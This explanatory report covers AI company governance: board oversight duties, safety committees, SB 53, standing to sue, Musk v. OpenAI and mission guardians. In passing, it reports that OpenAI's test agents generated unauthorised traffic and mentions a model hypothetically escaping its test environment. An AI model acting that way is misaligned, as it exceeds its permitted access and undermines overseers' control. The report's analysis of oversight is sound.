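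The boards of OpenAI and Anthropic already receive safety information, so it would be hard to accuse them of having no system. The system is more likely to fail by missing something. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described one such gap, which Anthropic disclosed in a Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rated Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging, so no one was warned.

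Directors cannot consciously ignore a warning that nobody recorded, so a gap like this would probably not make them liable. Managers have duties too. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers must watch for serious problems in their own areas and report them upwards. A safety manager who deliberately hid alarming test results from the board could therefore be liable even if the directors were not.

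The duty requires directors to pay attention but does not require them to reach a particular conclusion. A board that reads the testers' warning, questions the testers and then allows the release has met the duty, unless the directors know that the release is illegal.

### Should every AI company have a safety committee?

Fan and Nguyen propose that states go further and amend their corporate law to require every AI startup to have a board committee on AI safety. The committee would have three members, all independent directors and experts in the field. They would keep up with the risks, recommend a compliance framework to the full board, require regular audits and set up a structure for holding managers to the framework. Fan and Nguyen model the committee on a listed company's audit committee, which oversees the accounts and must handle complaints about them.

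Such a committee would have helped at Blue Bell, where no director was responsible for asking about listeria. It would also cost little compared with training a large model, though Fan and Nguyen accept that it would burden startups that need all their money to grow.

The main objection is that a committee without independent information or a veto changes little. Fan and Nguyen's committee could investigate and recommend, but it could not stop a release. It would rely on both in-house and outside experts, so managers could still shape much of what it learned. An audit committee is in a stronger position because outside accountants check the books against common standards, and a listed company needs their opinion to file its annual accounts. AI safety has no equally settled standards, and a company can release a model even after a critical review, as METR's experience shows.

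Finding independent members for the committee would also be difficult, because few people understand the most advanced models without having worked for, advised or invested in the companies that build them. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the National Venture Capital Association, a trade body for investors, could publish a list of candidates, but investors would then have some influence over who is on it. They also describe the committee as working for the benefit of shareholders, whose interests may conflict with the public's when delaying a release is expensive.

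Another problem with using state corporate law is that a company can reincorporate elsewhere, as SpaceX did when it left Delaware for Texas in 2024. A rule that applied to everyone selling AI in a state would be harder to avoid.

### Publishing who can say no

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) proposes that each laboratory start by publishing a governance map, which it can do without a new law. The map would show who can stop a model, who can override them and who must be told when that happens. Laboratories would also keep a register of important decisions. Before each one, staff would record the evidence, any objections, who is making the decision and whether anyone could still reverse it.

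The register would name one person as the owner of each decision, since committee members can easily assume that someone else was responsible. The public would see a summary, but objectors' names would stay confidential so that junior staff could speak up. Anthropic already does part of this, as its policy identifies two officeholders who make the final decision. Outsiders can learn much less about who is responsible from Google's Launch Review forum.

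Rosenbacke and colleagues also want laboratories to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. If a laboratory finishes a model every four months and a single team needs six months to check each one, then after two years the laboratory will have built six models and the team will have checked only three. Publishing these times would show whether people are still checking old models when the company starts to rely on new ones. It would not prove that any model is dangerous, and a quick check can be better than a slow one. At OpenAI, engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic from its test agents in May 2026, but the company did not grasp its significance until July.

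Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a map or register does not stop anything by itself. They point out that committees can exist without having influence, and want companies to report whether anyone has ever used or tested the power to stop a model. They would later add an outside supervisor, paid from a fund to which all the laboratories contribute, with the power to halt certain actions. In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. This access would greatly improve what outsiders can learn, but would not let them stop a release.

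Companies may also resist keeping such a register because a stockholder could use a written warning, and the name of the person who overrode it, as evidence in an oversight case. Some managers might respond by discouraging written objections, while others might take objections more seriously because they would have to explain in writing why they went ahead.

### What the law now requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework that describes their internal governance, and they must follow it. They must also send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which matters when a company keeps its most capable model for its own staff.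 The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 does not require a safety committee or give any particular person a veto. A company chooses its own governance arrangements and then has to keep to them. It can also limit what it is legally bound to do by writing a separate document for the act. Anthropic covers SB 53 in a document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May that applies only the relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework. A company that breaks a promise in its voluntary policy therefore does not necessarily breach the act.

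SB 53 also protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the most serious safety risks. The company may not punish them for telling the authorities, or a manager with power to investigate, about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They are also protected if they report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the act. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to share it with that person.

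This lets a worried tester bypass the executive who approves releases, and it gives the board information that managers might prefer to withhold. But the special protection does not cover contractors, or employees whose jobs have nothing to do with these risks, though other laws may protect some of them. Anthropic's policy is broader in some respects. Any member of staff can report a suspected breach anonymously, and if the report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

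The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out in more detail how a company should organise itself. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and checking severe risks, and give the people responsible enough authority and resources. They can comply by having a board committee or an independent body oversee the risks, and giving the job of monitoring them to an executive who does not run research or product development. This is close to Fan and Nguyen's committee, but does not require three independent experts. Signatories must also tell staff about their whistleblower policy every year. The code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

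In the United States, six companies have accepted deadlines under a voluntary accord signed with President Trump in September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported on 3 December. The minimum standards for internal controls that the auditors should apply are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring them.

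## Who can take an AI company to court over its mission?

Only someone with the right to sue can enforce a company's promise to benefit humanity. American courts require claimants to have standing, meaning a stake that the law recognises, and most people affected by AI don't have it. Large stockholders and state attorneys general have the clearest rights to sue.

| Claimant | Legal basis | Possible remedy | Main obstacle |
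|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholders | Directors' duties, including a PBC's duty to balance | A court order, or damages paid to the company | Courts defer to careful, disinterested directors |
| Attorneys general | Supervision of charities, and agreements such as OpenAI's memorandum | Removal of directors, return of assets, orders about future conduct | They can choose not to act |
| Donors | A charitable trust, or a condition attached to the gift | Enforcement of the condition, or return of the money | Most gifts carry no condition that the donor can enforce |
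| Co-founders | A contract, or their rights as directors | Damages, or enforcement of the promise | Founding promises are vague, and former directors have few rights |
| Employees | Employment and whistleblower law, or their shares | Compensation or reinstatement | The mission is rarely a term of their contracts |
| The public | Personal injury or false advertising | Damages or refunds | They need a loss of their own |

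### Stockholders

Stockholders of an ordinary corporation cannot use its directors' duties to protect the wider world. James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, sued, arguing that Meta was pursuing profit in ways that hurt the rest of the economy, and therefore hurt investors like him who owned shares in many companies. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed his case in 2024 because directors owe duties to stockholders only as investors in that company.

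Stockholders of a public benefit corporation can sue if its directors fail to balance profit against the other interests, but section 367 of the Delaware Code sets a minimum holding. In a private company, the claimants together need at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. If the company has *N* shares at a price of *p* dollars each, the minimum is

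the smaller of 0.02*N* and 2,000,000 / *p*

Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November 2026, their second day of trading, which gives

2,000,000 / 88.91 ≈ 22,500 shares

Two per cent of Anthropic would be roughly 340 million shares, worth about $30 billion. Claimants can combine their holdings to reach the $2 million threshold, so 225 people with 100 shares each would qualify. They keep the shares, so the $2 million is not a cost of suing. The shares are valued at their price on the day of the suit, so if a scandal had halved the price, the claimants would need about 45,000 shares between them.

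OpenAI is still private, so its stockholders must own the full 2% of its shares to sue, worth about $17 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Very few investors own that much, and they are unlikely to object that OpenAI puts too much weight on profit. If OpenAI goes public, the minimum will fall to $2 million in shares. SpaceX's stockholders may face a higher barrier, because Texas lets a listed company require stockholders to own up to 3% of its shares before they can sue on its behalf.

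Suing Anthropic is affordable, but winning would be hard because courts defer to directors who were informed and disinterested. A board that read its testers' objections before releasing a model could normally defend itself with minutes and expert reports.

The claimants must also follow the usual rules for derivative suits, in which stockholders sue on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. They must have owned shares when the directors made the decision, and they must usually ask the board to act first, unless most of the directors could not consider the request impartially. Directors seldom owe damages for an honest failure to balance competing interests, so the most realistic remedy is an order stopping a particular decision. Before suing, stockholders with a proper purpose can also ask to see minutes and other board papers, and they may learn more from these than from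 the company's own statement about its mission.

### Attorneys general

An attorney general has much more power over OpenAI than over Anthropic, because a charity controls OpenAI. A charity with a broad purpose exists for the public, but if any member of the public could sue, it would face repeated lawsuits from people who disagreed about what the purpose required. State law therefore generally leaves enforcement to the attorney general unless someone else has a special position, such as a seat on the charity's board or a right that a donor kept when making a gift.

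California's nonprofit law lists who can sue over a charitable trust, which is property that someone has a binding duty to use for a charitable purpose. The list includes the charity, its officers and directors, people with a contractual or property interest in the assets, and anyone the attorney general permits to sue.

In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a director who sues while in office can continue the case after losing her seat. A director who expects her colleagues to remove her over a dispute about the mission therefore has a good reason to sue before they do.

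Fewer people can ask a court to remove a director. OpenAI (2026) argued in a court filing that California allows only another director, a minimum number of the charity's members or the attorney general to make this request. The attorney general has ten years to bring a charitable trust case, so in principle he could challenge OpenAI's 2019 creation of a for-profit subsidiary until 2029.

But attorneys general do not have to use their powers. In April 2025, California's attorney general declined to join Musk's lawsuit. Attorneys general can also agree to relax conditions they have already negotiated. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, quoted Jesse Fried as saying he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to change the October 2025 agreement because its structure was hurting a stock market listing.

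If a public benefit corporation has no charity above it, Delaware's rules on such companies give the attorney general no role in enforcing the duty to balance interests. The attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke any corporation's charter for abusing its powers, but closing a company is far too drastic a response to most breaches of that duty.

The Future of Life Institute says in its index of AI companies that Nevada is different because its attorney general can sue a benefit corporation that drifts from its mission. Most states' benefit corporation laws are based on a model act that lets only the company, its directors, sufficiently large stockholders and anyone else the company names bring such cases. The claim about Nevada is doubtful because the index cites a news report, an article about versions of xAI's chatbot Grok and a notice from Nevada's secretary of state,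 but not the statute itself. Even if it is correct, it no longer matters for xAI, which gave up benefit status in 2024.

### Musk's case against OpenAI

Musk co-founded OpenAI's charity, donated to it and was formerly one of its directors, but he also owned a competitor. He gave about $38 million, or as much as $45 million according to some reports. He first sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew the case and filed a new one in federal court that August.

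By OpenAI's count, Musk made 26 claims, including fraud, racketeering and breach of charitable trust. Three were derivative claims on behalf of the charity, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed them because he had no standing to represent it. She also dismissed claims of false advertising and breach of fiduciary duty.

The claim about a charitable trust was more promising. If Musk's gifts had created a trust, he might be able to enforce it himself, but not if they were ordinary donations. In March 2025 the judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before a trial, but she said that if a trust existed, the balance "would certainly tip toward plaintiffs" (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026 she rejected a last attempt by OpenAI and Microsoft to avoid a trial (*OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, Bloomberg Government, 2026).

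Musk then had trouble choosing a remedy. That month he asked for disgorgement, which means making someone hand over the gains from wrongdoing. OpenAI's filing describes how his expert calculated the charity's gains:

claimed gain = value of the business × charity's share × portion due to Musk's gifts

For example, if the business is worth $500 billion, the charity owns 26% of it, and half of the charity's value is due to Musk, the claim is $65 billion. The charity would have had to pay that money to Musk. The expert accepted that part of the charity's stake would pass to him, an awkward result for a case about protecting a charity.

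On 7 April 2026, three weeks before the trial, Musk asked instead for the money to go to the charity. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the 2025 restructuring and supervise OpenAI's product releases and fundraising. OpenAI replied that recovering money for the charity was a derivative claim, which the judge had already said Musk could not bring. So he had a personal claim only if he asked for money that the charity would otherwise keep.

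OpenAI rightly argued that a judge would struggle to supervise every product release indefinitely. It also pointed out that Musk's expert on charities, David Schizer, had said he was concerned about OpenAI's earlier restructurings, not the one in 2025. Musk faced a difficult choice over which to challenge, because the attorneys general had accepted the 2025 restructuring and the earlier ones had happened long before he sued.

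Musk dropped his fraud claims on 25 April, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. That left claims against OpenAI for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and a claim that Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach of trust. The trial began two days later with an advisory jury, whose verdict would not bind the judge. Fortune (2026) reported that she would consider remedies in a second stage if Musk won the first.

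On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The time limits were three years for one claim and two for the other, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman ends not with a bang, but a whimper* (2026). They run from when a claimant knows, or with reasonable diligence should know, that he has grounds to sue. According to a report relayed in Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), the jury found that Musk had known of the restructuring plans by 2021. He had discussed a for-profit arm with his co-founders as early as 2017.

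Michigan Public (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict at once and dismissed the case. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). An appeal would be difficult because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. Fortune (2026) reported that when Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, the judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding.

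### What the verdict left open

The court decided only that Musk had waited too long to sue. Nobody ruled on whether his gifts had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI had breached it, or whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves at the charity's expense. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jury also did not decide whether Microsoft was responsible, or consider OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire its staff.

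So the case leaves open whether a charity can break its founding promises to donors, and whether donors can enforce them. OpenAI said the donations came without conditions, and no court has yet decided whether that is true. The verdict also does not stop an attorney general from suing, since neither California nor Delaware was a party.

Future donors can avoid much of the uncertainty by putting the condition in a written gift agreement and reserving the right to enforce it. Co-founders can do the same with a signed contract. Both groups would still have to sue promptly. OpenAI announced its capped-profit subsidiary in 2019, so other early donors would probably also be too late to challenge it.

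### Employees and the public

Employees can sue if their company punishes them for protected whistleblowing, but this right protects their jobs, and a court can uphold the claim without deciding whether the company followed its mission. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief supporting Musk's case. Outsiders can use such a brief to offer a judge information or arguments, but it does not entitle them to a remedy.

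Shares may give employees a better claim. An Anthropic engineer with 22,500 shares has enough to sue alone over the balance, and colleagues with smaller holdings can combine theirs to qualify. Few people will want to sue their current employer, so former employees are more likely to bring a claim.

Members of the public have no claim over the balance, but they can sue over harm to themselves. Gioino reported that OpenAI faces several wrongful-death suits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to self-harm and violence. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in 2026, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT despite serious risks to users. An ordinary corporation could face the same claims, because they do not depend on OpenAI's mission. The families' main difficulty is proving that the chatbot caused the harm.

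Customers might argue that a company's claims about its mission were false advertising. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court allowed a false advertising suit over Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. At the time anyone in California could bring such a suit, but voters changed the law in 2004, and private claimants now have to show that they lost money or property. Someone who pays for Claude because Anthropic promises to develop AI responsibly would also have to show that a specific promise was false and that it affected the purchase.

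### What a stock market listing adds

Buyers of a company's shares can sue if misleading statements cost them money. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares issued under a registration statement can claim if it contained an important falsehood or was misleading because it left out a fact. They do not have to prove that anyone lied. Another federal rule, Rule 10b-5, covers other statements, including interviews and blog posts, but the claimant must show that the speaker knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was. It also covers private share sales, so it already applies to OpenAI.

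For someone who still holds the shares, the basic measure of loss under section 11 is

price paid, up to the offer price − value when the buyer sues

Suppose Anthropic's filing had seriously misdescribed its safety work, and its shares fell from the $83 offer price to $60 when the truth came out. A buyer of 1,000 shares could claim up to $23,000. The buyers of all 1.127 billion shares in the offering could together claim almost $26 billion, though Anthropic could reduce this by proving that part of the fall had another cause.

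Mission statements seldom support a claim that a company misled its investors, because courts treat vague promises and self-praise as "puffery" that no reasonable investor relies on. Investors sued Goldman Sachs over statements such as its principle that clients' interests always come first. The Supreme Court said in 2021 that judges should consider how generic a statement is when deciding whether it affected the share price, and an appeals court ended the class action in 2023. Anthropic's aim of developing AI for the long-term benefit of humanity is at least as vague as Goldman's principle.

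Specific statements about safety carry more legal risk for companies. An explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine killed 29 people in 2010. Massey had published injury rates and described its safety record as better than the industry average, and investors sued, alleging that these claims were misleading. A judge allowed the case to proceed, and it settled for $265 million. An AI company would run a similar risk if it said that its filters against bioweapons covered every use of its model when they did not.

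Warning investors about risks helps a company defend itself, but the warnings must be honest. Alphabet warned that privacy failures could damage its business without mentioning that it had already found one in its social network, Google+. The Ninth Circuit let the investors' lawsuit proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. A laboratory that warns that a model "could" escape its test environment would have a similar problem if one already had.

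A US statute also protects many company forecasts, but not those made in an initial public offering. Judges may still excuse a forecast in a prospectus if it came with clear warnings.

Securities law is an unreliable way to enforce a mission because investors must have lost money to sue. If a company breaks a safety promise and its share price rises, its investors have no loss to claim, however much the public suffers. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, can act without proving that investors lost money, but the company's statement must still have been important to them.

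### Should more people be able to sue?

Lévesque (2026), in *Coming Soon*, expects stock market listings to weaken companies' incentives to put their missions first, but also to create openings for shareholder activism. She suggests that civil society groups use the stricter accountability rules for listed companies. Under Section 367, a foundation could buy about $2 million of Anthropic stock as an ordinary investment and gain the right to sue over later decisions. This would need no new law, but the foundation would still have to overcome the court's deference to the directors.

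Other reforms would give more people standing. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most states have adopted, lets the person who created a charitable trust sue to enforce it. California has not adopted it, and it would not help a donor whose gift created no trust. Some courts also hear claims from people with a special interest in a charity. The legal scholars Mary Grace Blasko, Curt Crossley and David Lloyd found in 1993 that courts were more willing to hear these claims when the alleged misconduct was extreme or the attorney general was not doing enough. But a special interest is hard to define when the charity is meant to benefit all of humanity.

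The main objection to making suits easier is that it would attract opportunists. If defending against a weak claim would cost a company $20 million and settling would cost $5 million, the company has a good reason to settle. American merger litigation shows the risk. In 2013 stockholders challenged more than nine in ten large mergers, and many of the cases ended with small additions to the merger documents and fees for the lawyers. Delaware's courts became much stricter about such settlements in 2016.

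Musk's case supports this objection. OpenAI's lawyer called the lawsuit a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk owned xAI and had offered $97.4 billion for the charity's assets a year before the trial. Preventing claimants from receiving money would not solve this problem. Even after Musk asked for the damages to go to the charity, xAI could have benefited from a court order that slowed OpenAI's releases.

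A self-interested claimant can still be right, and a lawsuit can uncover facts the public would not otherwise learn. The directors' sworn accounts of Altman's dismissal and Kolter's evidence that his committee had delayed models both came from Musk's case. An attorney general who investigates privately may learn just as much but publish little of it.

California's permission system is a reasonable compromise. A private claimant can pay for a charitable trust case, while the attorney general can refuse permission to a competitor or to someone with a weak claim. The system does not help if the attorney general is unwilling to confront a large local employer. In Britain, a separate regulator oversees community interest companies, which are businesses with a social purpose, and can investigate them and remove their directors. An American version could cover public benefit corporations that are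 not controlled by charities, but it would need enough staff and expertise to judge decisions about advanced AI.

A company could also sign a contract giving an independent organisation the right to enforce specific promises, such as a minimum period for safety testing. Courts could judge a broken testing promise more easily than a failure to benefit humanity, and only one outsider would have the right to sue. The company would still have to volunteer for this, and it might choose an organisation unlikely to sue.

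## Do mission-protecting structures change what AI companies do?

Lawsuits over a company's mission are hard to bring and harder to win, so a structure such as Anthropic's Trust or OpenAI's Foundation has to work mainly by changing what directors and managers decide. Most scholars who doubt these structures expect the people guarding the mission to give in to commercial pressure and do too little to protect it. Fried and Reiter think they may also go too far in protecting it, and hurt both the investors and the mission. Very few AI companies have such a structure, so some of the evidence comes from companies in other industries, including ice cream and chocolate makers and Danish industrial companies.

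### Why guardians may do too little

Hart and Zingales, who coined the term "amoral drift", disagree with the economist Milton Friedman's view that companies should pursue only profit, because a company can often avoid doing harm more cheaply than anyone else can repair it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* gives the example that not burning coal is more efficient than removing the pollution from the air afterwards. Shareholders who dislike pollution should therefore want the company itself to act.

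Even so, such a shareholder will usually sell to a bidder who plans to pollute. Suppose she owns 100 shares, and the bidder offers $10 a share more than they are worth. She would give up $5,000 to prevent the pollution if the choice were hers alone. If the chance that her shares decide the outcome is one in 100,000, refusing the offer is worth only

$5,000 / 100,000 = $0.05

to her, while accepting it is worth $1,000, so she sells. Directors may put profit first even without such a bid, because many believe that the law requires them to.

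Anthropic now has versions of the defences that Hart and Zingales suggest, including commitments in its charter. A hostile bidder cannot buy control of it, so if it drifts towards profit, the cause will be something else, such as pressure from superstakeholders (essential staff and suppliers who hold equity).

The chapter discusses ways to weaken the profit motive itself. A company could give its staff more shares if it met safety goals and fewer if it had accidents. But someone would have to measure safety, and such awards usually pay out after three years, while some dangers may take decades to appear. A company could also borrow cheaply by issuing debt that turns into shares if it abandons its mission, which would dilute the holdings of everyone who had pushed for the change. According to the chapter, though, too few investors would probably buy such debt.

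Levine-Schnur and Ofir (2025), in *GenAI Models and the Hybrid Governance Trap*, examine what happens to knowledge when millions of people rely on AI companies' models for information, and are sceptical of companies that claim to combine profit with public commitments. In a passage that Fried and Reiter quote, they say that directors appointed to serve the public usually have no shareholder backing or money to bargain with, so their influence is "largely symbolic". This description fits Anthropic's trustees, who have no financial stake, better than the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of the business. "Largely symbolic" also understates the influence of a safety committee that has delayed models.

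Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, reached a similar view shortly after the OpenAI board tried and failed to dismiss Altman. He wrote that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive", because AI companies need so much money from investors. He concluded that governments would have to address the catastrophic risks. Two of the directors who had tried to dismiss Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, came to agree, arguing in The Economist in May 2024 that AI companies must not govern themselves.

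In an earlier study with Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, Tallarita examined more than 100 sales of companies to private equity firms under state laws that allowed but did not require directors to consider employees, customers and communities. The directors bargained for shareholders, and often for executives and themselves, but seldom obtained any protection for those other groups. This is a bad sign for public benefit corporations, whose directors have similar freedom. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI, because shareholders elected the directors in the study, while a trust or a charity chooses most of the directors at those two companies.

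Fried and Reiter accept that government officials can do only so much to regulate a technology that changes this fast, and that guardians inside a company could therefore be useful. But they doubt that guardians will reliably do what their designers hope.

### The Ben & Jerry's case

Fried and Reiter's "mission guardians" are self-appointed people who can override investors for the sake of a company's mission. Investors cannot replace them, and nobody can easily pay them for results, because a benefit to humanity is much harder to measure than a profit. Guardians may therefore pursue a cause at great expense and still fail. Fried and Reiter say that guardians at OpenAI and at Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream company with progressive politics, have caused "double trouble" by harming investors and also bringing about the opposite of what they wanted.

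Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978. By 1999 the company's share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought it. To get the deal, Unilever agreed to an unusual eleven-seat board. Unilever filled two seats, and the nine independent directors chose their own successors. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. The board was responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and could stop the chief executive from licensing the brand in ways that damaged it.

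The two sides kept their disagreements private for two decades. The board later said that in 2008 it objected to closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, because this would devastate the local economy, and that Unilever agreed to keep it open. If that is accurate, the board made a profit-seeking owner accept a real cost.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, which ran until the end of 2022. The independent directors had made the decision against Unilever's wishes. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a promise to stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The directors told NBC they had not approved this promise. Israeli law made a partial withdrawal difficult because it barred a company from selling in one place while refusing to sell in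 another.

At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever investments. The licensee sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the rights he needed to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors had wanted to end sales in the territories, but their decision led to a settlement that let sales there continue indefinitely.

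The directors then sued Unilever, which settled in December 2022 and promised $5 million for human rights groups. Unilever later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or their growers. The directors sued again in 2024, alleging that Unilever had broken its promises and blocked their public statements.

Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, in December 2025. Magnum imposed a nine-year limit on directors' terms, which removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two colleagues. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In January 2026 former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

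### How much does an ice cream company tell us about AI?

The dispute hurt Unilever, but it is hard to say how much. Fried and Reiter write that Unilever lost billions of dollars of market value during the dispute. Its shares lost almost $10 billion in July 2021, but it had just published disappointing results, and the news report they cite attributes the fall to rising commodity prices. They also mention that Unilever's chief executive announced his departure in 2022. By then, his very expensive bid for another company's consumer health business had failed, and an activist investor had joined the board. Fried has disclosed that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes the paper discusses.

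The two missions also differ because an AI company's mission concerns the product itself. A boycott does not change the ice cream, and customers who disagree about the boycott cannot settle the matter by testing the product. A model that helps someone make a weapon could ruin the investors as well as hurt the public, so guardians and investors have more in common at OpenAI than they had at Ben & Jerry's. They still disagree when a danger is uncertain and delay is expensive.

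Ben & Jerry's guardians may also have exceeded their role. Their founding documents focused on matters such as sustainability, charity and ingredients, and described the mission as "nonpartisan". Fried and Reiter argue that a position on Israel did not fit these documents. OpenAI's mission of benefiting all of humanity leaves its directors far more room for interpretation. That supports the concern about unaccountable guardians, even if the Ben & Jerry's case is a poor guide to what AI guardians would do.

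The comparison is weakest on power. The guardians failed in both cases because they could not carry out their decision: Ben & Jerry's owner still controlled the assets that its licensee needed, and OpenAI's staff could leave for Microsoft. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the Ben & Jerry's directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power. One could therefore conclude that these guardians had too little power, not too much. A board that could have stopped the sales, or kept OpenAI running without Altman, might have harmed investors and still achieved its aim.

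Fried and Reiter count only three companies with guardians of this kind: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two of the three arrangements have failed, but they have operated for about 35 years in total, so the rate is roughly one failure every 17 years. The sample is small, and nobody knows how many harmful decisions the guardians prevented.

van den Hoek (2025), in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, drew a different lesson from Ben & Jerry's. She found that the directors' formal control of the board was "surprisingly resilient" and protected the mission far better than Unilever's contractual promises did. Mission statements, general vetoes and OpenAI's profit caps offered little protection by comparison. She was writing before Magnum changed the rules and the independent directors lost their seats, so the board turned out to be less resilient than it looked. But it had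 lasted 25 years under an owner that wanted profits, and van den Hoek thinks the founders' real mistake was selling the company at all.

Fried and Reiter do not expect OpenAI's guardians to cause another crisis soon. The present directors presumably got their seats partly because people expected them to behave differently from their predecessors. They also have reasons not to intervene, since competitors have caught up, engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere, and the Foundation gains when the company makes money. Fried and Reiter therefore also think the directors may do too little in the near future. They worry more about later directors, whose behaviour nobody can predict, just as nobody in 2000 expected Ben & Jerry's board to fight its owner, Unilever, over Israel.

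### Foundations that want profits

Foundations or trusts control many successful companies. Fried and Reiter examine two such companies and argue that the companies' success should not reassure OpenAI's investors.

The Hershey Trust has about 80% of the votes at the chocolate company Hershey and uses the income to support a school. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints a majority of the shareholder-elected directors at the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. It funds medical research and other good causes, and aims to give the company a stable base. Both need their companies to keep making money, so they mostly want what other investors want. The OpenAI Foundation may conflict with investors because its mission can require it to give up a profitable product. Mozilla, Bosch and Patagonia avoid this conflict by having no outside investors.

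Hershey's history shows that shared aims do not always prevent trouble. In July 2002 its trustees announced plans to sell their controlling stake, and the share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale, saying it would harm the local community. The trustees abandoned the sale, and the price fell to $65. The legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated in 2008 that blocking the sale had cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. The OpenAI Foundation could face similar pressure because it answers to two elected officials.

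Researchers have studied larger numbers of foundation-owned companies in northern Europe and have generally found them about as profitable as companies with ordinary investors. Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen compared 113 foundation-owned companies in Denmark, using data from 2003 to 2008, and found that they were more profitable when there was more "managerial distance" between the foundation and the business, for example when different people ran the two. Hansmann and Thomsen think this distance makes a foundation's directors behave like outside owners who judge the business by its results.

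Anthropic has some of this distance, because no trustee sits on its board. OpenAI has little, because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. However, Hansmann and Thomsen measured profits, so their results suggest that separate boards supervise a business better but don't show whether they would make an AI company more cautious.

Børsting and Thomsen came closer to measuring social conduct. In 2017 they reported that Danish foundation-owned companies paid their employees better and kept them longer than comparable companies. Foundation ownership may change how a company treats people, but founders who give their companies to foundations may already have run them generously, and treating staff well is often good for business. Neither study tests what happens when a foundation's purpose is to stop its company from selling something.

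### Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compared

In November 2026, Lévesque compared the legal structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with their conduct. All three say they want to benefit humanity. If structure mattered greatly, their different structures should lead them to behave differently despite this shared aim, and OpenAI's behaviour should have changed as its structure did.

Lévesque found that the companies converged. She writes that "they all ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve any conflict in favour of their financial interests. She attributes this to their constant need for capital.

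Several public decisions fit her conclusion. OpenAI dropped its explicit ban on military uses in January 2024, and Google withdrew its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. In a leaked July 2025 message, Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from Gulf states. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators, but said it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

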